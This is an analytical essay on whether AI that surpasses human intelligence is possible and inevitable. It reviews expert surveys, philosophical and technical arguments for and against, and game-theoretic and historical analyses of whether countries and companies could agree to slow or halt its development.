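In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Fellows are researchers honoured for a long record of important work. His only question was when "we will achieve Superintelligence", and he used Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 of 193 fellows replied. Of those, 25% said never, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, 7.5% said in 10 to 25 years and none said within 10 years.

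BioEdge reports that Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92% of the fellows thought superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll and was surprised to be counted among those who saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni's headline could as easily have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable".

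Etzioni's critics were right that he had merged two different opinions. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 had to give the same answer as one who expected it in the year 3000, and neither agreed with the 20 who said never. But the alternative headline also overstates the result. The poll didn't ask for probabilities, so a fellow who thought superintelligence was only 60% likely would presumably have picked a date. At most, the 75% shows that three quarters of those who replied thought it more likely than not.

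On that reading, 25% of the fellows had a p below 50%, compared with 4% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents. However, superintelligence is a much more demanding standard than HLMI. When Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, the median answer from the most-cited authors was only 50%. Senior researchers in both polls seem to have been fairly sure that machines would match humans, but much less sure that they would then greatly surpass them.

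Dafoe and Russell also warned against trusting experts who say "never". On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. One example can't show how often such experts are wrong, but it does show that even a leading expert can fail to foresee an invention in their own field.

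### Doubts about scaling

Journalists often cite a more recent AAAI survey as evidence that researchers doubt AGI. It had 475 respondents, 67% from universities and 19% from companies, according to a post by van der Weij. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported in 2025 that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. More than 60% thought a system close to human reasoning would need symbolic methods, in which programs work with explicit facts and rules.

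The question was whether one particular method would be enough. TechSpot reports that Russell, who contributed to the AAAI's report, thinks the companies' huge bet on scaling is misplaced. Yet Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, had told an audience of AI safety researchers that "almost no one thinks that this is impossible", meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. That audience was hardly neutral, but a person can doubt scaling and still think such AI is possible.

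Doubts about a method mostly affect when experts expect AGI to arrive. A researcher could be certain that AGI will arrive one day but give scaling only a one in four chance of being enough. Suppose she expects a median wait of 10 years if scaling is enough, and 40 years if someone has to find a new idea. If the chance of arrival stays constant from year to year in each case, her overall median wait is about 28 years. She would be among the 76% who doubt that scaling is enough, but would still put the probability that AGI will ever arrive at 100%.

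Since the survey, AI has solved nearly all of FrontierMath and proved the Riemann hypothesis. These results are evidence against the view that current methods would soon stall, but they don't settle the question the AAAI asked. People still dispute whether AI has reached AGI, in the sense of matching people at most intellectual work, and companies have not only made their models bigger but also trained them to reason at length and connected them to other software. Lean, the program that checked the Riemann proof, is a symbolic system, so that result gives some support to people who expected symbolic methods to matter.

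Respected researchers still doubt the method. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, argues that there is far more to intelligence than language, and proposes combining language models with probabilistic programs and models of how people reason under uncertainty. This proposal for building human-like intelligence presupposes that people can build it.

### The case that it is possible

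The mathematician I. J. Good made the best-known argument that machines could become far more intelligent than people. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's view that someone would probably build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

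Good's argument has two gaps besides the date. It starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone, so it gives no reason to think people can build one. And a machine that is better than people at designing machines might not be able to design one better than itself, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tries to fill these gaps. Chalmers, a philosopher, splits the argument into three steps:

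- There will be AI of human-level intelligence before too long, which means within centuries.
- If there is, there will soon be AI of greater than human intelligence, where "soon" means within years or decades.
- If there is, there will soon be AI far more intelligent than people.

Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning unless something prevents it. Someone who thought each step 90% likely, given the one before, would put the probability of all three steps at 73%.

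Chalmers gives two arguments for the first step. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding or planning, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Evolution needed billions of years and a planet full of organisms, and it may have been extremely lucky, since nobody would be around to notice the planets where it failed. Even so, its success shows that ordinary matter can be arranged into something as intelligent as a person.

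The other supporting argument is brain emulation. If the brain is a machine whose parts follow physical laws, engineers could in principle scan one and simulate its neurons on a computer. The copy should behave as the original did. The engineers would need a good enough account of what each part does, but not a theory of intelligence.

The second step depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if improving it leads to more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. In a report on a talk Chalmers gave in 2009, The New Atlantis notes that brain emulation isn't extendible either. A more accurate copy of a brain is only more like the original. So the most direct argument for human-level AI doesn't lead directly to AI above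 that level, although a faster computer could run the copy at many times human speed. Machine learning looks much more extendible, because companies have made models more capable by improving the training and adding computing power.

The third step requires each increase in intelligence to bring a large enough increase in the ability to design the next system. Chalmers allows that this may fail because there may be little room above the human level, or because returns may diminish. More intelligence also might not bring the other abilities that people care about. A disaster or a shortage of resources could stop the process, and people could decide against building such systems or actively prevent others from building them. Chalmers considers motivational obstacles more serious than limits on capacity.

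Critics object that, with so many exceptions, the argument amounts to saying that something will happen unless something stops it, which is a fair objection to using it as a forecast. But most of the exceptions are about luck and choice, and the argument from evolution and brain emulation doesn't depend on them. Anyone who thinks a machine can't match a person has to explain what brains do that no machine could.

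### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas gave a reason in 1961, using a theorem Kurt Gödel had proved thirty years earlier. The theorem covers any set of axioms and rules, F, that a computer could apply and that includes basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a statement, G, which amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, it would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it can't prove G, which means G is true.

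Lucas argued that whatever a computer can prove corresponds to some such system. A mathematician who understands Gödel's reasoning can see that the system's G is true, but the computer can't prove it, so Lucas concluded that no computer is equivalent to her mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and proposed that the brain uses undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate.

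The weak point of the argument is its assumption that the mathematician knows F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that conditional statement too. The mathematician goes further than the computer only if she also knows that F is consistent. She may know this for a simple system. But a system that captured everything she can prove would be enormously complicated, and she would have no way to check it for contradictions. It might well contain some, since people make mistakes.

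People also face sentences of the same kind. In a reply to Lucas, C. H. Whiteley suggested one that amounts to "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas can't assert it without contradiction, while everyone else can see that it's true, but that doesn't make him less intelligent than they are.

Penrose's argument has little to do with whether humans or machines are better at mathematics. A machine that could never prove its own Gödel sentence could still prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for 150 years, as Claude did with the Riemann hypothesis. And if Penrose were right about the physics, engineers might one day build devices that use it. Such a device would still be a machine, though not a computer in the ordinary sense. Chalmers gives a similar reply.

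### Skills nobody can write down

Dreyfus, who refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey, had been attacking AI research since the 1960s. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that experts don't work by following rules. A good driver sees a gap in traffic and takes it, and a chess master sees a strong move before analysing it. He thought they can do this because they have bodies, needs and long experience of what matters in a situation. If a programmer tried to write this knowledge down as rules, each rule would need another rule for when to apply it, and so on without end. Dreyfus also thought that AI researchers mistook early successes for steps toward general intelligence.

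This was a strong objection to the AI of 1972, which consisted mostly of rules people had written. It is much weaker against neural networks, which learn from examples and often do things nobody can express as rules. Brain emulation also avoids it, because the programmer would write rules for neurons, not for driving.

The rest of the objection is that intelligence needs a body. AAAI (2025) partly agrees in a chapter on robots and other embodied systems. People leave out of their writing the everyday knowledge that they expect everyone to share, and watching videos doesn't teach a system how to act. A system that can act in the world can try things and find out what causes what. But the chapter adds that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning about causes. Even if intelligence does need a body, engineers can build robots, and the chapter says there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles"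 to embodied machines that perform at human level or better.

The chapter's confident view comes from people who work on such machines, so they may be too hopeful. According to the chapter, nobody can yet build a robot that matches people across a broad range of tasks. But Dreyfus's argument does not seem to explain why a body has to be made of flesh.

### A proof that learning is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most technical argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that the mind is a kind of computation and that an equivalent program could exist, but argue that nobody can find it by learning from data because the search would take an astronomical amount of time.

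Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. A string of n zeros and ones describes each situation. She needs to find a program, no longer than some limit, that gives a human-like response slightly more often than chance would. Her method only needs a non-negligible chance of finding one.

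Van Rooij and colleagues compare her task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a set of questions with yes-or-no answers and is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. They must work out which is true. Computer scientists have proved this problem NP-hard, and nearly all of them believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient general solution.

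Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could run it on the questions and answers, then test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, she would know that a perfect program exists, and if it kept failing, she would know that none does. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which no method can do, so it can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", and that claims that AGI is inevitable and near are false.

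Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in this reasoning. The proof requires Dr. Ingenia's method to succeed on any data that an efficient process could generate, including encrypted data. But she only needs it to work on human behavior, which is far from arbitrary. For example, chess players obey the rules of chess, and people write sentences with grammar. Computer scientists have known for decades that no efficient method can learn every pattern, but this doesn't show that no efficient method can learn human behavior.

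Guerzhoy points out that every step of the proof would still hold if human behavior were replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then imply that no program can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but one did so in 2012. It would even imply that no program can feasibly learn to tell light pictures from dark ones.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behavior mathematically and then show that it is hard to learn. They would also have to account for learning systems' built-in tendencies, which suit some kinds of data. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, succeeded partly because their design suited images. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behavior is learnable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

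The objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. But according to Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij and Guest repeated in June 2026 that no amount of training could bring AI to human-level cognition, or even close.

Another problem with applying the proof to whether AI will surpass people is that Dr. Ingenia succeeds only if her program does what a person might do. Chess programs beat grandmasters partly by playing moves that no grandmaster would consider. Even if imitating people were infeasible, a machine might still do their work better by a different method.

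### Systems nobody can model

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the most sweeping claim, that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They think the mind is entirely physical, but argue that a computer can only run a mathematical model and that nobody can adequately model a system as complex as a person in a changing environment.

The main reason Landgrebe and Smith give is that such systems are non-ergodic, which means that averages over many cases don't reveal what will happen in one case over time. They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. The average gain is 5% per round, but a win and a loss together multiply the money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. Machine learning relies on new data resembling the training data, and they argue that human life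 keeps producing situations that don't, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the brain's equations and the initial state of about 10^26 particles, which nobody could measure. Chalmers's version of brain emulation would require much less detail. If thinking depends on how neurons respond to one another, engineers can ignore most of what the particles do, just as someone can copy a calculator without tracking its atoms. Nobody knows yet how much detail a working copy would need.

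A better reply starts from Landgrebe and Smith's own point that the human brain responds well to non-ergodic situations without any preparation. The brain does this without a complete mathematical model of the world or of itself, so a system can cope with novelty without such a model, and they don't show why only a biological system could. People also have no guarantee that their experience will carry over to new situations, so the lack of a guarantee isn't a special weakness of machines.

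Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on sequences that are absent from their training material. They published this on 9 October 2026, six weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no training material can have contained. They could answer that mathematics has fixed rules and so is not a complex system in their sense. That would preserve their main argument, but they would have to give up the general prediction. Their criticism of benchmarks is more convincing. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on the programming test SWE-bench Verified after finding that 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited were seriously flawed and that several companies' models could reproduce some of the answers from memory. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests can't show whether AI has the ability being tested.

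### Is there one thing to surpass?

Some researchers object to the question itself, because people differ in memory, judgment, imagination and social skill, and there may be no single scale for ranking minds. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged this problem and asked about professions partly to avoid it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?*, most contributors to a June 2026 journal issue on psychology and AI reject the view of AI as a rival that will eventually outperform people. Two of them, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Tailia Malloy, argue for AI designed to complement human thinking.

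The objection is strongest when a machine is better at some things and worse at others. Suppose an AI beats every person at nine kinds of work and loses to most people at the tenth. Whether it is more intelligent overall depends on how much the tenth counts, and there may be no right answer. But if it beats everyone at all ten, it is ahead however they are weighted. HLMI, as ESPAI defines it, requires machines to outperform people at every task, and full automation of labor requires the same for every occupation, so neither needs a single scale. The objection applies more to AGI, because many definitions require only "most" work or an average across abilities.

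Chalmers also defends the argument for an intelligence explosion, which needs only some ability that helps a system create successors with more of it, and other abilities that tend to rise along with it. Skill at AI research could be that ability, whether or not it counts as intelligence. Whether other abilities would rise with it is a factual question, and the main one that divides forecasters who agree about how fast AI research is speeding up.

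### How the arguments would change a forecast

The arguments against differ in what they would do to a forecast if they were right.

| Argument | Effect if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems | The probability of AGI is zero. |
| Lucas and Penrose on Gödel's theorem | Zero for a computer equivalent to the human mind, but not for one that does people's work better, or for a machine that uses the brain's own physics. |
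| Van Rooij and colleagues on learning | Practically zero for AI that behaves like people, but not for AI that does the same work differently. |
| Dreyfus on embodied skill | Zero for programs made of written rules. For other AI, later dates if it needs capable robots. |
| AAAI respondents on scaling | Later dates, since someone has to find another method. |
| Little room above the human level | Zero for superintelligence, with no effect on HLMI. |
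| No single scale of intelligence | A different question: which abilities, and how many of them? |

A forecaster can give these arguments partial weight. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that Landgrebe and Smith are right, her probability of AGI can't be above 95%, however fast AI improves. To go below 50%, she would have to think an argument of this kind is probably right, or expect something else to prevent AGI. The replies are strong enough that a few percent for all the impossibility arguments together seems reasonable. Most of any further doubt about whether AI will surpass people has to come from what people might do.

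## Could people decide not to build it?

A feasible technology can go unused for decades. Airlines flew passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, and none has done so since, although engineers still know how. The planes were noisy and expensive, and too few people were willing to pay to fly on them. Similarly, AI that surpasses human intelligence would be built only if someone wants to build it, can afford to and is allowed to.

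### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post, they urge the whole industry to pause and governments to negotiate an international agreement. These positions are consistent because the forecast assumes that no such slowdown happens.

The overall chance of an event is lower than its chance if nobody slows down, and the same applies to the surveys that assume undisrupted science. If SAR has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown strong enough to rule it out that year, the overall chance is 56%. Forecasts that assume no slowdown can't show that an event is unavoidable, because they exclude the futures in which people avoid it.

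The Forecasting Research Institute attached no such condition to its question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), so its panellists had to allow for bans and treaties themselves. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100. The remaining 20% covers every reason AGI might not arrive by then, including a lasting ban. So the typical expert on the panel seems to think people are unlikely to prevent AGI for that long.

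### The argument from competition

A company that gets to advanced AI first keeps most of the profit, but if its AI causes a catastrophe, everyone shares the loss. Each company therefore has a reason to go faster than is best for the group. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top human experts in every scientific field. Gan assumes that racing companies would take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, if the companies followed a common rule that served their joint interests, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%. One company slowing down alone would reduce the risk much less, since its rivals would slow only part of the way.

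The exact numbers depend on Gan's assumptions, but even under the common rule, the companies finish in less than six years. Ending the race between them delays the event but doesn't prevent it, because they still want what they are building.

Governments make a similar argument about each other. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". In September 2026 President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's article on *Pacing the Frontier* (Collins, 2026). China's government dismissed American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

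Falling costs make the argument stronger over long periods. As chips get cheaper and training methods spread, more groups can afford to build a given system, and a ban has to stop all of them. Suppose there is a 4% chance each year that someone builds the system despite a worldwide ban. The chance that the ban has failed is then 34% after ten years and 87% after fifty, and it keeps rising towards 100%. If the number of capable groups doubled, the yearly chance would roughly double.

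A ban could last forever only if its yearly chance of failing kept falling. If that chance started at 4% and halved every decade, perhaps because inspections improved or a taboo took hold, the ban would have about a 44% chance of never failing. So if the pressure to break a ban fades, competition doesn't make it certain that someone will build the system.

### A game with two countries

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) uses game theory to examine the choice between racing and holding back. Two countries each decide whether to start a process in which AI builds better AI. Each country that builds gains 1 but also causes expected damage of 0.75 to both countries. This table shows one country's payoffs, and the other country faces the same game.

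| | The other builds | The other holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **It builds** | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| **It holds back** | −0.75 | 0 |

Each country does better by 0.25 if it builds, whatever the other does. Both therefore build and end up with −0.50, although both would have had 0 if neither had built. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma, and people usually have it in mind when they say that competition makes advanced AI inevitable.

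Small changes to the game lead to different outcomes. Conitzer varies the damage, and the same payoffs also show what penalties and verification could do.

| Change | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Damage falls to 0.25 | Both build, and both gain from it. |
| Damage rises to 1.5 | Neither builds, even without an agreement. |
| A builder can expect a penalty above 0.25 | Neither builds. |
| Each has more than a one-in-three chance of catching the other in time to respond | An agreement not to build can hold. |
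| Damage is 1.5, but a second builder adds none | Each does what it expects the other to do. |

Penalties deter cheating only if cheats are likely to face them. If the penalty is 0.5 and the chance of detection is 40%, a cheat loses 0.2 on average, less than the 0.25 gained by building. At a 60% chance of detection, the average loss is 0.3, so building leaves the cheat worse off.

Verification can deter cheating without any outside penalty. A country that builds in secret gets 0.25 if nobody notices, but −0.50 if the other country notices in time and builds too. If the chance of being noticed in time is one in three, building in secret averages zero, the same as holding back, so any higher chance makes it worse than holding back. The threat to respond is believable because a country that discovers the cheating loses less by building too (−0.50) than by doing nothing (−0.75).

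In the last row of the table, such AI is either always disastrous or always safe, so a second project adds no risk. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't. But if one is going to light a candle anyway, a second candle won't change whether the house burns, so the other may as well enjoy one too.

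Much of the disagreement about whether anyone can stop AI is therefore about how dangerous it is. Someone who puts the damage at 0.25 sees no reason to stop, and someone who puts it at 1.5 thinks a well-informed government would stop on its own. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) argues that the damage is high because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner may be the AI rather than one of the sides. Governments would also have to believe this to stop, because they will act on the damage they expect.

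### How long could an agreement last?

An agreement to pause has to keep working as the technology changes. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Once the leader stops, the follower would need 12 months to catch up because it would have no new advances to copy. That gives the leader time to notice cheating and respond.

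The time a follower would need to catch up by cheating shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep installing chips. A follower that cheated after two years would catch up in less than six months. The faster a cheater could catch up, the more monitoring the countries need, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's main example, that happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out a pause from the start.

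These dates rest on invented national payoffs, so they aren't forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The mechanism is more plausible than the numbers, and it depends on chips continuing to accumulate. An agreement that also limited the supply of chips would make Gan's dates later.

Gan counts the financial cost of inspections but leaves out their effect on security. Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country to its rival. For example, inspectors with enough access to confirm that a data center isn't training a forbidden model may also learn how to train one.

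### Technologies that people have held back

Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people don't always build whatever is useful. Her examples of technologies that people have slowed or abandoned include human cloning, genetic modification of people, geoengineering, nuclear power and some vaccine research. Several had obvious economic value, and countries often held back without a treaty.

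**Human cloning** is the closest example of a technology that people decided against. Thirty years after the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, nobody has shown that they cloned a person, although scientists in China cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries ban human cloning, and most people find it repellent. Editing the genes of human embryos that become babies is a related taboo, and China imprisoned a Chinese scientist who did it, even though the work might have given the country a lead.

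A fairly small team could attempt human cloning, as with advanced AI, and each country had to decide separately not to do it. But a cloned child would take twenty years to grow up and would give no company or army much of an advantage. AI earns money at every step towards the system that would be banned, and the line between what is allowed and what isn't is less clear than it is for cloning.

Scientists have paused their own research before, in genetic engineering. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers largely complied. They met at Asilomar in California the next year, agreed on safety rules and resumed the work. AI researchers could also agree on conditions for continuing, but the biologists mostly worked at universities, without investors waiting for a product. Their pause also delayed the technology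 only briefly.

Nuclear arms treaties show that bitter rivals can limit a technology that both consider vital. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits that each could check, partly by using satellites to count missiles. Inspectors could similarly count AI chips and look for large data centers, which use a lot of electricity. Better software is much harder to see, and it reduces the number of chips someone would need to break an agreement.

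The treaties also came after both countries had built thousands of warheads, so they are evidence that people can limit how many weapons exist, but not that people can decide against building the first one. Even one superintelligent system might make a limit on numbers pointless. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties.

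Biological weapons show how an agreement can fail when nobody can check compliance. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning them, which had no inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons program for years.

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-destroying chemicals, is the best example of nearly every country giving up something profitable. It succeeded partly because companies could make substitutes. AI that is excellent at medicine but can't do AI research might be a partial substitute for superintelligence, if companies could build it without coming close to building superintelligence.

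These cases show that people sometimes hold back a useful technology. They are weaker evidence that people could hold back AI that surpasses human intelligence, because none combined large profits, military value and steadily falling costs. They are also too recent to show that restraint can last for centuries.

### Current proposals

Most proposals would delay AI that surpasses people or set conditions for building it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be developed safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported developing it. More than 70,000 people have signed. They include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI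 Superintelligence Ban* (2025). A signatory could believe that the conditions will be met in fifteen years or that they never will be.

The AI Futures Project, to which Lifland and colleagues belong, proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it. In its plan, as Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, let AI develop until it matches top human experts in 2035, and then pause until 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers. The five-year pause is much longer than any that holds in Gan's main examples, so it would need cheaper monitoring or tighter limits on chips.

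In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for AI companies to agree among themselves on limits on superintelligence. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

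Such limits need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model's average uncertainty about the next word, or piece of a word, is the same as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. That can make a model much better at its work without making it better at predicting text.

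Companies have so far agreed to less than this. On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan's paper on the AI race between companies, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

Members of the US Congress have proposed stronger measures, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. Each of the three main proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

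| Proposal | What else it would do |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Set up evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The US government has already held up releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But a company can automate its research with a model it never releases. Limiting the growth of capabilities would address such internal use more directly, and only the SAFE AI Act includes limits of this kind. Most of that bill's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If that happened in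 January 2027, they would start in July 2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect SAR.

### Do AI researchers want to slow down?

More than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to a 7 November news report, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Because this is a secondhand account, the figure is best treated as rough until it is checked against the survey's original questions and sample.

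In a 2024 University College London survey of AI researchers, four in ten respondents said that AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said that it should, according to Tech Brew. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show how much opinion has changed.

Majority support among researchers for slowing down also doesn't make a slowdown likely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, both countries build even though each would prefer that neither did. The researchers' support matters more if it persuades governments to pay for verification, or if enough of the people a company needs refuse to do the work.

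### Does calling it inevitable help to bring it about?

Predictions can change what people do, but in the two-country game they do so only under some conditions. If each builder causes damage of 0.75, a country gains by building whatever it expects the other to do, so talk of inevitability makes no difference. Such talk can decide the outcome if the first builder causes damage of 1.5 and a second adds none. Building then gives a country −0.50 whatever the other does, while holding back gives it 0 if the other also holds back and −1.50 if the other builds. Holding back is therefore better only if the country puts the chance that the other will build below one in three. If each becomes convinced that the other will build, both build.

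The atomic bomb project is some historical evidence for this effect. In 1939 Leo Szilard and other physicists urged the US government to act because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany gave up on a large bomb program in 1942, but the Americans didn't know that and kept going. They learned the truth in late 1944, but the work continued, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat was almost alone in leaving. Without that fear of Germany, the United States might still have built a bomb later for other reasons.

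There is less evidence about AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favored a slower pace, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Low expectations could be keeping them from a result they all prefer, or an agreement could in fact be infeasible. In the University College London survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were keener on fast development, but their enthusiasm may have led them to that belief.

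Some people who expect superintelligence soon, including Lifland and colleagues and the company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, have responded by trying to slow it down. Telling people that superintelligence is close may therefore affect them differently from telling them that nobody can stop it. An experiment could test this by giving some officials the first message and others the second, then asking how much they would spend on inspecting data centers.
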